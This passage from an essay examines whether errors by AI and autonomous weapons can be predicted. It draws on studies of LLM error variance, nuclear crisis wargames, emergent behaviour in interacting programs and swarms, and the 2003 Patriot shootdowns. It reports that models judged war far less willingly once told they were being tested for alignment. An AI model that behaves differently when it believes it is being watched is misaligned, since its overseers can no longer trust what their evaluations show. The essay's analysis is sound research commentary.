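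Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. They applied this test to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. Five skills qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a more capable model, only one skill qualified, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors.

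A better model will have fewer groups above a fixed threshold, so these figures don't prove that GPT-4o's errors are more scattered. But someone who had learned every pattern on the list would have no warning of almost 90% of the model's errors. Lowering the threshold would add patterns, but each added pattern would produce more false alarms.

In one experiment, 20 doctoral students in language technology and friends of theirs were taught about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo. They first said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions on various subjects. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating when the model would fail.

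| Subject | Correct forecasts before teaching | Correct forecasts after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

On the subjects where they got worse, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An army that gives its officers a list of a machine's weaknesses would have the same problem. "Unreliable in dust" is easy to apply, but "unreliable in cluttered scenes" leaves each officer to decide what counts as clutter. The experiment was small and had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

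The 2023 experiment measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. This measure may have hidden a real benefit, because people can know that a model will probably fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. For example, a lookout may be right to distrust a recogniser in fog but be no better than it at identifying objects.

People also have to adjust how much they rely on a machine after watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and its failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

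The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rate people had just watched, a chance to use the tool would have been worth about 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by less than the tool's value did, though people also had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because they are more surprising.

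The experiment measured how much people relied on the system rather than how well they could predict its mistakes, but Anthis and colleagues use it to distinguish being unlike a person from being hard to predict. A machine can be unlike a person and still be easy to predict if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is clear enough. For example, people are rarely confused by pocket calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else.

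### Errors that change from one run to the next

Even someone who knows every pattern in a model's mistakes can't foresee an error that appears on one run and disappears on the next. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error in language models is of this kind. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about AI safety, and fixing faults in real software.

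The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question, with a fresh random draw every time. They used these answers to calculate the bias and variance for each question, and then variance's share of the total error. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and compared this with passing every check.

Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was still much less consistent than the shorter half, although it was about equally accurate. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a sign that another run might give a different answer, but not necessarily that the first answer is wrong.

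Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. They also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. This happened because bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions as the models grew, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones. A larger model may therefore make fewer mistakes on hard problems, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may differ from run to run.

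Hägele and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simpler setting when they trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently. Small deviations tend to accumulate over a series of steps unless something corrects them.

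One remedy is to combine several answers. If E is the number of independent answers in the average, then

error of the average = bias² + variance ÷ E

Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.10 and its variance is 0.30, so variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.13, which reduces variance's share of the error to 23%. The researchers confirmed this pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Telling models to reason for longer also made most of them slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller than the natural difference in consistency between short and long answers.

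A headquarters using a model for advice could ask it the same question thirty times and average the answers before acting, but a drone can't average the results of repeated attacks. Averaging also doesn't remove bias, including the errors that different models share.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in this study, and their figures may differ. The study also included no military tasks and no attempts to mislead the models. The best available evidence about language models in military settings comes from simulated crises.

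### The same crisis, many times over

Most crisis simulations have no correct answer, so they can show how much decisions vary but not how often they are mistaken. The same limit applies to the officers' disagreement about acceptable civilian deaths.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game, 80 times in each set-up. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, which was the newest of the three models and the least like the experts.

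The models also failed to reproduce the differences between people. Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists in some games and as "aggressive sociopaths" in others, but the models' decisions did not differ significantly. When the models wrote out the discussions between players, the players got along implausibly well.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models but compared them with graduate students instead of experts. Student groups and six models chose from the same menus of actions in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland and a crisis over Taiwan. Depending on the model, its choices matched the students' in 25% to 54% of 63 decisions in the first round and 16% to 33% of 45 decisions in the second.

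This doesn't show that the models became stranger as the crises went on, because the study compared them with only one set of student decisions. A second group of students might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) has a similar limitation. It had one human committee and one GPT-4 committee each handle the crisis once, which can't show how much either committee's decisions would vary.

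The evidence on how much the models themselves vary between runs is much better. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons and varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

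| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers is a demanding standard, because a model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time would give it five times in a row on only 59% of prompts (0.9⁵). But the differences between runs were often serious. On nearly a quarter of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Most of the nuclear answers were threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses.

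A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. DeepSeek was less consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Officers who consulted it only once might or might not see the nuclear answer, depending on chance.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with these figures. No study seems to have put current models and military experts through the same crisis repeatedly and reported how much each group's answers varied. It is therefore still unknown whether a model is more predictable than a general in a crisis.

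Other studies suggest that human answers vary more from person to person than a model's answers do from run to run. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that experts gave diverse and sometimes conflicting answers in security surveys, while language models converged on moderate, general advice, even when the researchers had them answer as different kinds of expert.

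Models also made similar choices to one another in the Colonel Blotto tournament described in *Not Yet* (2026). In this game, players divide their forces between several contests without seeing the opponent's plan. In one round, 88.8% of the numbers that the models assigned ended in 0, 1 or 2. The human players spread their choices more widely and did better. Predictability is a handicap in this game because an opponent who knows a player's habits can assign slightly more force wherever that is enough to win.

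However, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that language models were more volatile than people in a game where the players' separate guesses had to add up to a mystery number.

### Small changes in the question

Forecasters can often predict which way a change in circumstances will shift a model's decisions. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave several models 128 versions of a decision about military intervention, 100 times each. The models differed widely in how often they chose to intervene, but public support and the chance of victory generally influenced them more than the costs did. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a world with several competing powers raised the rate of war by 5 to 30 percentage points over the basic version of the game for all four models.

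It is hard to know in advance which details matter. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values for the chance of success, public support, economic cost, civilian deaths, and military deaths. In half the trials, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

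The facts of each scenario stayed the same, but the average score for willingness to go to war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. The score fell for all 20 models, and for one it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This changed mainly because the chance of success and public support had less effect. The effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase across the models in general.

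Someone who had seen this experiment could predict the effect of the same sentence very well, but few people would have guessed beforehand how large the effect was. An officer who knew the scores for only one version of the question would badly misjudge the answers to the other.

Wargames with AI players show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites Payne's study as finding that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. League and Dawson therefore expected something similar in their own game, a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue.

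Instead, the AI players found ways to avoid war. They did so again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The two suspect that escalation depends more on the goals a game sets than on the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

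For a military user, this is another distribution shift problem. A model that looked restrained behaved quite differently when instructed to "resolve the dispute on our terms", which is a very ordinary thing for a government to want.

### Where the argument for predictable mistakes holds

Supporters of autonomous weapons have their strongest case with software that applies fixed rules to a narrow task. For example, engineers can read the rules of a close-in gun that fires at fast objects approaching a ship and work out many of its mistakes in advance. Their forecast may still fail if something unexpected flies past, but they know what criteria the gun uses to select targets.

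A recogniser that has stopped learning fits the argument less well. Its errors are systematic, but they can still surprise everybody if they come from an undiscovered cue like the mud. The argument holds for such a system in conditions that developers have examined, as long as the errors depend on something users can foresee, such as dust.

A language model used to advise a headquarters may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, but this variation is unusually easy to measure. An officer can ask the question ten times in a few minutes. If eight answers recommend waiting and two recommend a strike, the officer learns that a single answer could have been misleading. Ten identical answers are less informative, because they may all contain the same mistake, and rewording the question might change them all.

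Agentic systems fit the argument worst, because each step changes what the system will see at the next. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of taking its usual course at each step and never returns to it after departing. It will stay on that course through a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and through a 50-step task only about 36%. Engineers who have kept a full record can find the step at which the agent departed, but to predict that step they would need to know which reports it was going to open and what those reports would contain.

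## What emergent behaviour is and why it is hard to foresee

Emergent behaviour comes from the interactions between a system's parts, so people can study every part and still not see it coming. By contrast, when a recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank, the error is in one part, and engineers can study that part on its own. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, illustrates emergent behaviour with ants. Thousands of them build complex underground nests that nobody would expect from watching one ant. He thinks complex AI systems are likely to show emergent behaviour in real conflicts.

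Emergent behaviour can be welcome. *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, considers whether it will make connected military systems more effective and whether it will have unintended consequences.

### Two booksellers

The biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how two simple pricing programs produced a result that neither owner can have wanted. A member of his laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

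Both prices were higher the next day, and Eisen kept checking until the pattern was clear. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, which would explain the markup.

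If bordeebook's price starts at P, then one round later it is

P × 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 × P

and after n rounds it is P × 1.2684ⁿ. The price therefore rises by about 27% a day and is almost eleven times as high after ten days. The formula fits what happened. Soon after the discovery, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, which eight more rounds would raise to about $23.7 million. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. By then somebody had apparently noticed, because the next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

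Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. In a test against one, bordeebook's program would have set a price 27% above the competitor's and left it there. When the two programs respond to each other, prices climb if the product of the two factors is above 1 and sink if it is below 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% made them climb, but bordeebook could not have worked that out without knowing the rule.

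Once Eisen knew both rules, he could forecast the prices by multiplication alone. He and his friends even began to think about ways to profit from the forecasts. Each seller knew only its own rule and didn't regularly check its own prices.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use the word "emergence" for two different ideas. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about its parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules its parts follow. It may still be deducible from those rules, perhaps after a lot of calculation.

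The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) sets a stricter test for the weak kind. The behaviour must follow from the rules and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". Anyone who wants to know the system's state after 1,000 steps must work through all 1,000. The booksellers' prices are emergent by Chalmers's looser test, because they surprised people, but not by Bedau's, because the formula gives the price on day 50 without anyone having to calculate the 49 before it.

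Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to work out, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. But one pattern of five cells grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find this out was to run it. There can't be a general method for telling whether any given pattern will ever settle, because Conway proved that patterns in the game can carry out any computation.

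People can still make some predictions about a system like this. Many patterns in the game produce "gliders", small groups of cells that travel across the grid. People generally cannot tell by looking at a random starting pattern whether it will soon produce one, but they can run many random patterns, count how many do, and reliably estimate the probability for the next. Emergent behaviour can therefore have a well-known rate even when individual cases are unpredictable, just as a recogniser can.

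The military argument requires only weak emergence. A critic of autonomous weapons has to show only that nobody will deduce a swarm's behaviour before it attacks something, not that deducing it is impossible. Supporters can answer that if the behaviour follows from the parts, engineers should simulate it. They should, but under Bedau's definition the simulation needs every relevant rule and every outside condition, including what the enemy does. If the real enemy acts differently from the simulated one, even an exact result may describe a situation that never occurs.

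*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that emergent behaviours "cannot be fully anticipated or measured". This is fair if it allows that they can be partly anticipated and measured. But the paper's evidence is mostly invented scenarios, such as a weapon that is supposed to reduce gunfire and starts attacking fireworks. The gliders show that partial measurement is possible, and it may be enough for a commander.

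### Bugs, chance and new abilities

Some surprises are bugs rather than emergent behaviour. A bug is an error in one part, such as a wrong line of code, and it is still there when engineers examine that part alone. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter's software has more than 20 million lines, so even these low rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Scharre distinguishes such bugs from "system failures", in which nothing has broken and the failure comes from interactions that nobody anticipated. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study that applies the same idea to AI agents. Each agent may follow its design and instructions while the group does harm.

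Bugs and emergent behaviour are not always clearly distinct. Eisen remarks that neither pricing program had a built-in "sanity check", and a strict programmer might call that omission a bug. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral. So emergent failures can be easy to fix, but they are hard to find because inspecting any one part will not reveal them.

Emergent behaviour is also different from chance. The Game of Life contains no randomness, yet it still surprises people. Independent random errors tend to average out in a large fleet, but interaction can amplify a small error at every step.

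AI researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones turn out to have, such as arithmetic with long numbers. These abilities may seem to appear suddenly partly because of how people measure them. If a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy on each digit, its success rate on ten-digit answers jumps from 11% to 60%. Testers have some chance of discovering such abilities by examining the model on its own, because they belong to a single model. But a group of machines can do something unexpected even when none of them has gained a new ability.

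### How interactions produce surprises

The booksellers' prices rose through feedback, in which the effects of one action influence the next. Feedback can also keep a system stuck. Yasseri (2017), in *Never mind killer robots*, describes research on the automatic programs that edit Wikipedia, all of which are meant to improve it. Some pairs of programs undid each other's edits for years, and nobody noticed. In an essay on AI agents, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls older autonomous systems relatively predictable because they followed known rules. That may be true of a single system, but the Wikipedia programs also followed known rules, and anybody could read their code.

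The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. The number of combined states grows much faster still. If each part can be in any of five states, 10 parts have nearly 10 million combinations and 100 parts have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist as saying that autonomous software has too many combinations of states to test them all.

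Yasseri concludes that unpredictability increases "exponentially" as a system gains members, but counting combinations doesn't prove this. The air in a tyre contains an enormous number of colliding molecules, but its pressure is easy to predict. Most combinations may make no difference, and engineers can prevent many others by limiting which parts affect each other. Yasseri's own research supports this objection. The editing programs worked together much more efficiently on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, despite similar technology and almost the same rules, and Yasseri attributes the difference to the people who ran them.

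In a closely coupled system, whatever happens to one part affects the next at once, which leaves people no time to step in. The booksellers' programs completed only one round a day, so their owners had weeks to intervene. At one round a second, the price would have risen more than tenfold in ten seconds. Scharre similarly argues that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an attentive passenger real control at low speed, but may give an inattentive one only "the illusion of control" on a motorway in dense traffic.

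The last mechanism is adaptation. When the parts of a system change in response to one another, a forecast based on their earlier behaviour goes out of date. Bedau describes a computer model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search for food and reproduce if they find enough. Their offspring inherit slightly altered habits. Because the creatures eat the food and get in one another's way, each one's success depends on the others' habits, so the habits that work keep changing.

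Even so, the model had regularities. In one version the creatures' mutation rate could itself evolve, and it repeatedly fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's habits at once, the rate rose sharply and then returned to its old level. Someone who had watched a few runs could have forecast the overall course of the next, though not which creature would do well. For weapons that learn from each other in the field, the equivalent of watching those runs would be many trials against an adapting opponent, which would have to resemble the real one.

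AI systems may become less predictable when they interact with different systems. The trade publication Verdict reports an experiment in which the company Emergence put AI agents into a simulated world. According to the company's Satya Nitta, agents built on one model were predictable by themselves but less so among agents built on other models. Two of them began setting fires, and one later voted to remove both itself and its partner from the world. Nitta concludes that language models alone are the wrong foundation for systems such as drones and vehicles, but one company's simulation is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The observation about mixing models still matters for war, where opposing sides are bound to use different systems.

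### Forces that answer each other automatically

Two opposing armies can be in the same position as the booksellers. Suppose Red's software responds to every wave of Blue drones by sending 0.9 times as many, and Blue's software responds to every Red wave by sending 1.3 times as many. Red's government might call its rule restrained, and Blue's might call its own a modest safety margin. But the product of the two multipliers is 1.17, so each side's waves grow by 17 percent every round.

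Suppose Blue's radar mistakes a flock of birds for ten Red drones. Blue launches 13 drones, Red answers with about 12, and each later Red wave is 17% bigger than the one before. Red is sending about 48 drones at a time after ten rounds and about 231 after twenty. If Blue had matched Red's numbers instead, the product of the two sides' factors would have been 0.9, and the waves would have shrunk to three or four drones after ten rounds and eventually died out. The waves grow only if Blue's factor is above 1.11, and Blue can't calculate that threshold without knowing Red's rule.

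A real spiral would eventually end, because forces run out of drones and real software would take more than numbers into account, but it might start a war first. It would also be harder to foresee than the booksellers' spiral. The sellers' prices were public, and a biologist worked out both pricing rules in a few days. Armies keep their rules secret and change them to mislead the enemy, so Blue can test its software against a model of Red's, but hardly against the software Red actually uses.

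Speed is the other difference. Financial markets have had "flash crashes", in which trading programs reacted to each other so fast that prices collapsed before people understood what was happening. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists an equivalent "flash war" among the possible failures of autonomous weapons, but battlefields have no circuit breakers (CNAS, 2018).

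An army could set a limit for its own side, for example a rule that the software may answer two waves by itself but needs an officer's approval for a third. In the example, this rule would have given Blue's officer a chance to discover the birds. But nobody can stop both armies at once, the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders. If only Blue pauses, Red may use the pause to attack, so Blue has a reason to make the limit loose or to drop it in a crisis, when it would be most useful. Two governments could agree on limits in peacetime, but each would have trouble checking the other's software.

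Two human generals who always reply with slightly more force than they received will also end up in a spiral of escalation. But they usually take hours or days over each round, and in that time someone may ask what the first ten drones were.

### Normal accidents and their critics

In a 1984 book, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents in nuclear plants and other hazardous systems are "normal", even when the systems are carefully designed. He meant that these accidents result from the way a system is built, not that they are frequent. They will happen sooner or later in any system that is both complex and closely coupled, because complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody has imagined, and close coupling lets the result spread before anyone has understood it.

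UNIDIR's paper cites one of Perrow's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators had the information but no way to make sense of it, and they did not believe some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

The usual remedies can also backfire. Engineers add backups in case a part fails, but each backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Ten components form 45 pairs, and adding ten backups raises the number to 190. People who trust the backup may also take more risks. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, explains that there is no ideal way to organise the staff either. Complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the details, while close coupling requires central control because there is no time for local improvisation. Perrow thought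 that no organisation could meet both requirements.

A rival school points out that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and the US Navy's nuclear submarines, run complex and dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. Researchers who studied these "high reliability organizations" found that they train constantly, study their failures, and let experienced people overrule procedure or rank when a situation demands it. They can also shift between central and local control as circumstances change.

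The two schools are more compatible than they seem. Suppose that a well-run system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%, so the system will most likely have none, and its record will seem to show that good organisation works. But among 100 such systems, the chance of at least one disaster in the same period is over 99%. The important unknowns are the annual chance of a disaster and how far good management can lower it, and neither theory gives a number for either.

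Perrow's theory is also of limited use for forecasting. It identifies which kinds of system will have accidents, but the accidents it describes unfold in ways nobody has imagined. A commander who accepts the theory will prepare for surprises in general, for instance by limiting how many weapons operate at once.

Autonomous weapons make the optimists' remedies harder to apply. Aircraft carriers are safe largely because experienced people stand close to the machinery and can intervene. UNIDIR doubts whether a culture of reliability among operators is enough when the weapon is working far from them. Safety also competes with other aims. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may prefer radio silence to supervision, and may not want friendly weapons to behave too predictably in case the enemy learns to counter them.

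*Machine Failing* objects that both schools start too late, when the system is already in service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made while engineers are still developing the concept. Some accidents that look like freak interactions had a known cause. In 1991, for example, an American Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile because of a software fault that technicians had already identified and written a correction for. Calling every surprise emergent can therefore excuse designers and buyers too easily, because a fault that surprised some people may have been known to others.

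### Reliable swarms of unpredictable drones

Trusilo describes a case where unpredictability seems to do no harm. In a swarm, each drone's behaviour may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. One of Trusilo's examples is the Hunter 2-S, a drone made by the Emirati company Halcon. Several of these drones coordinate, and nobody can fully predict how a group will divide its work, which makes the group harder to defend against and more likely to achieve its objective.

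In a simple example, ten drones have to search ten sectors, and each has a 90% chance of surviving. If every drone keeps to its own sector, all ten must survive to complete the search, which has a 35% chance of happening. If the drones can redistribute the work so that any eight are enough, the chance of success rises to 93%. But then nobody can say beforehand which drone will be where.

The gain isn't automatic, however. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the common assumption that swarms cope well with failures. They programmed ten small wheeled robots to stay together and move towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light was falling on it, but not which direction the beacon was in. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference pushed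 the whole group towards the beacon. This worked only with at least five robots, so the movement towards the beacon was a property of the group.

The researchers then made some robots fail on purpose and measured how long the others took to get clear of them. They tested each kind of failure ten times.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
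| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot that couldn't move but kept signalling did much more harm than one that had failed completely. The other robots were programmed to stay near any robot that signalled, so the immobile one held them back, while the completely failed one was just an obstacle. An engineer who examined the signalling robot alone would have ranked the failures the other way round, because a robot with working sensors is in better condition than one that has failed completely.

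Larger swarms did not solve the problem. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that the time to get clear grows in proportion to the number of robots, and larger swarms also have failures more often. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, their model gives a swarm of ten a reliability of about 0.97, but a swarm of 40 only 0.5. The model assumes that every failure is of the worst kind and that large swarms tolerate the same share of failed robots as small ones, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. One remedy is to deal with faults before they hinder the swarm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues that many faults develop gradually, and reports that this approach worked at least as well as waiting for a failure in almost every case tested.

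Armed drones could have a similar weakness. A drone with a damaged camera and a working radio might keep reporting that its sector is empty, so the others would stay away from that sector. An enemy could try to produce the same effect by corrupting the messages between the drones, without damaging any of them. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that safe behaviour by a group depends on sound local information and on the channels its members use to coordinate.

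Whether Trusilo's trade is a good one depends on what would count as harm. If the swarm is unarmed and its job is to find survivors after an earthquake, it hardly matters which drone finds them, so it makes sense to judge the swarm by whether it covers the area as a group. But if each drone can attack by itself, a single one can hit a school bus even when the other nineteen perform well, so judging the group is not enough.

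Adding drones then makes the mission more likely to succeed but also makes a wrong attack more likely. If each drone launched in the search also has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target, independently of the rest, going from ten drones to twenty raises the chance that at least eight survive from 93% to almost 100%, and the chance of at least one wrong attack from about 10% to 18%. Someone who saw only the mission's success rate would count the change as an improvement.

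Trusilo accepts that the answer depends on the level at which people evaluate the system, and thinks this is why opponents and supporters of swarms can both be right. Designers can also change the level at which harm arises. If the swarm attacks only when two drones have separately identified the target, one drone's error can't cause an attack unless the second drone makes the same error. If the drones instead share one map and act on whatever it shows, a single false report can send all twenty to the bus.

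## Accidents that arose from interacting parts

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The findings of official investigators in both cases help to show whether the harm came from one part or from an interaction between parts, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether more testing would have found it.

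A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight.

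### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the plane began its descent, the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

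The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to reply. The programmed criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq.

The identification system could still have saved the plane. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's encrypted query, known as Mode 4. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Pilots had procedures for flying with a broken transponder, but this crew didn't know theirs was broken.

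Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic around them. (The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.)

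The defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the downing of the Tornado. A reply in Mode 4 would have prevented the launch, and US Central Command came close to blaming that one broken part, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited to fire, because the plane's flight path was changing. The crew didn't wait because the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

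The Army had been warned about several of these weaknesses. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had also shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. More testing would have helped little unless somebody acted on the results.

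### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Once the computer had identified a target, an order to switch the launchers back on would therefore work as an order to fire.

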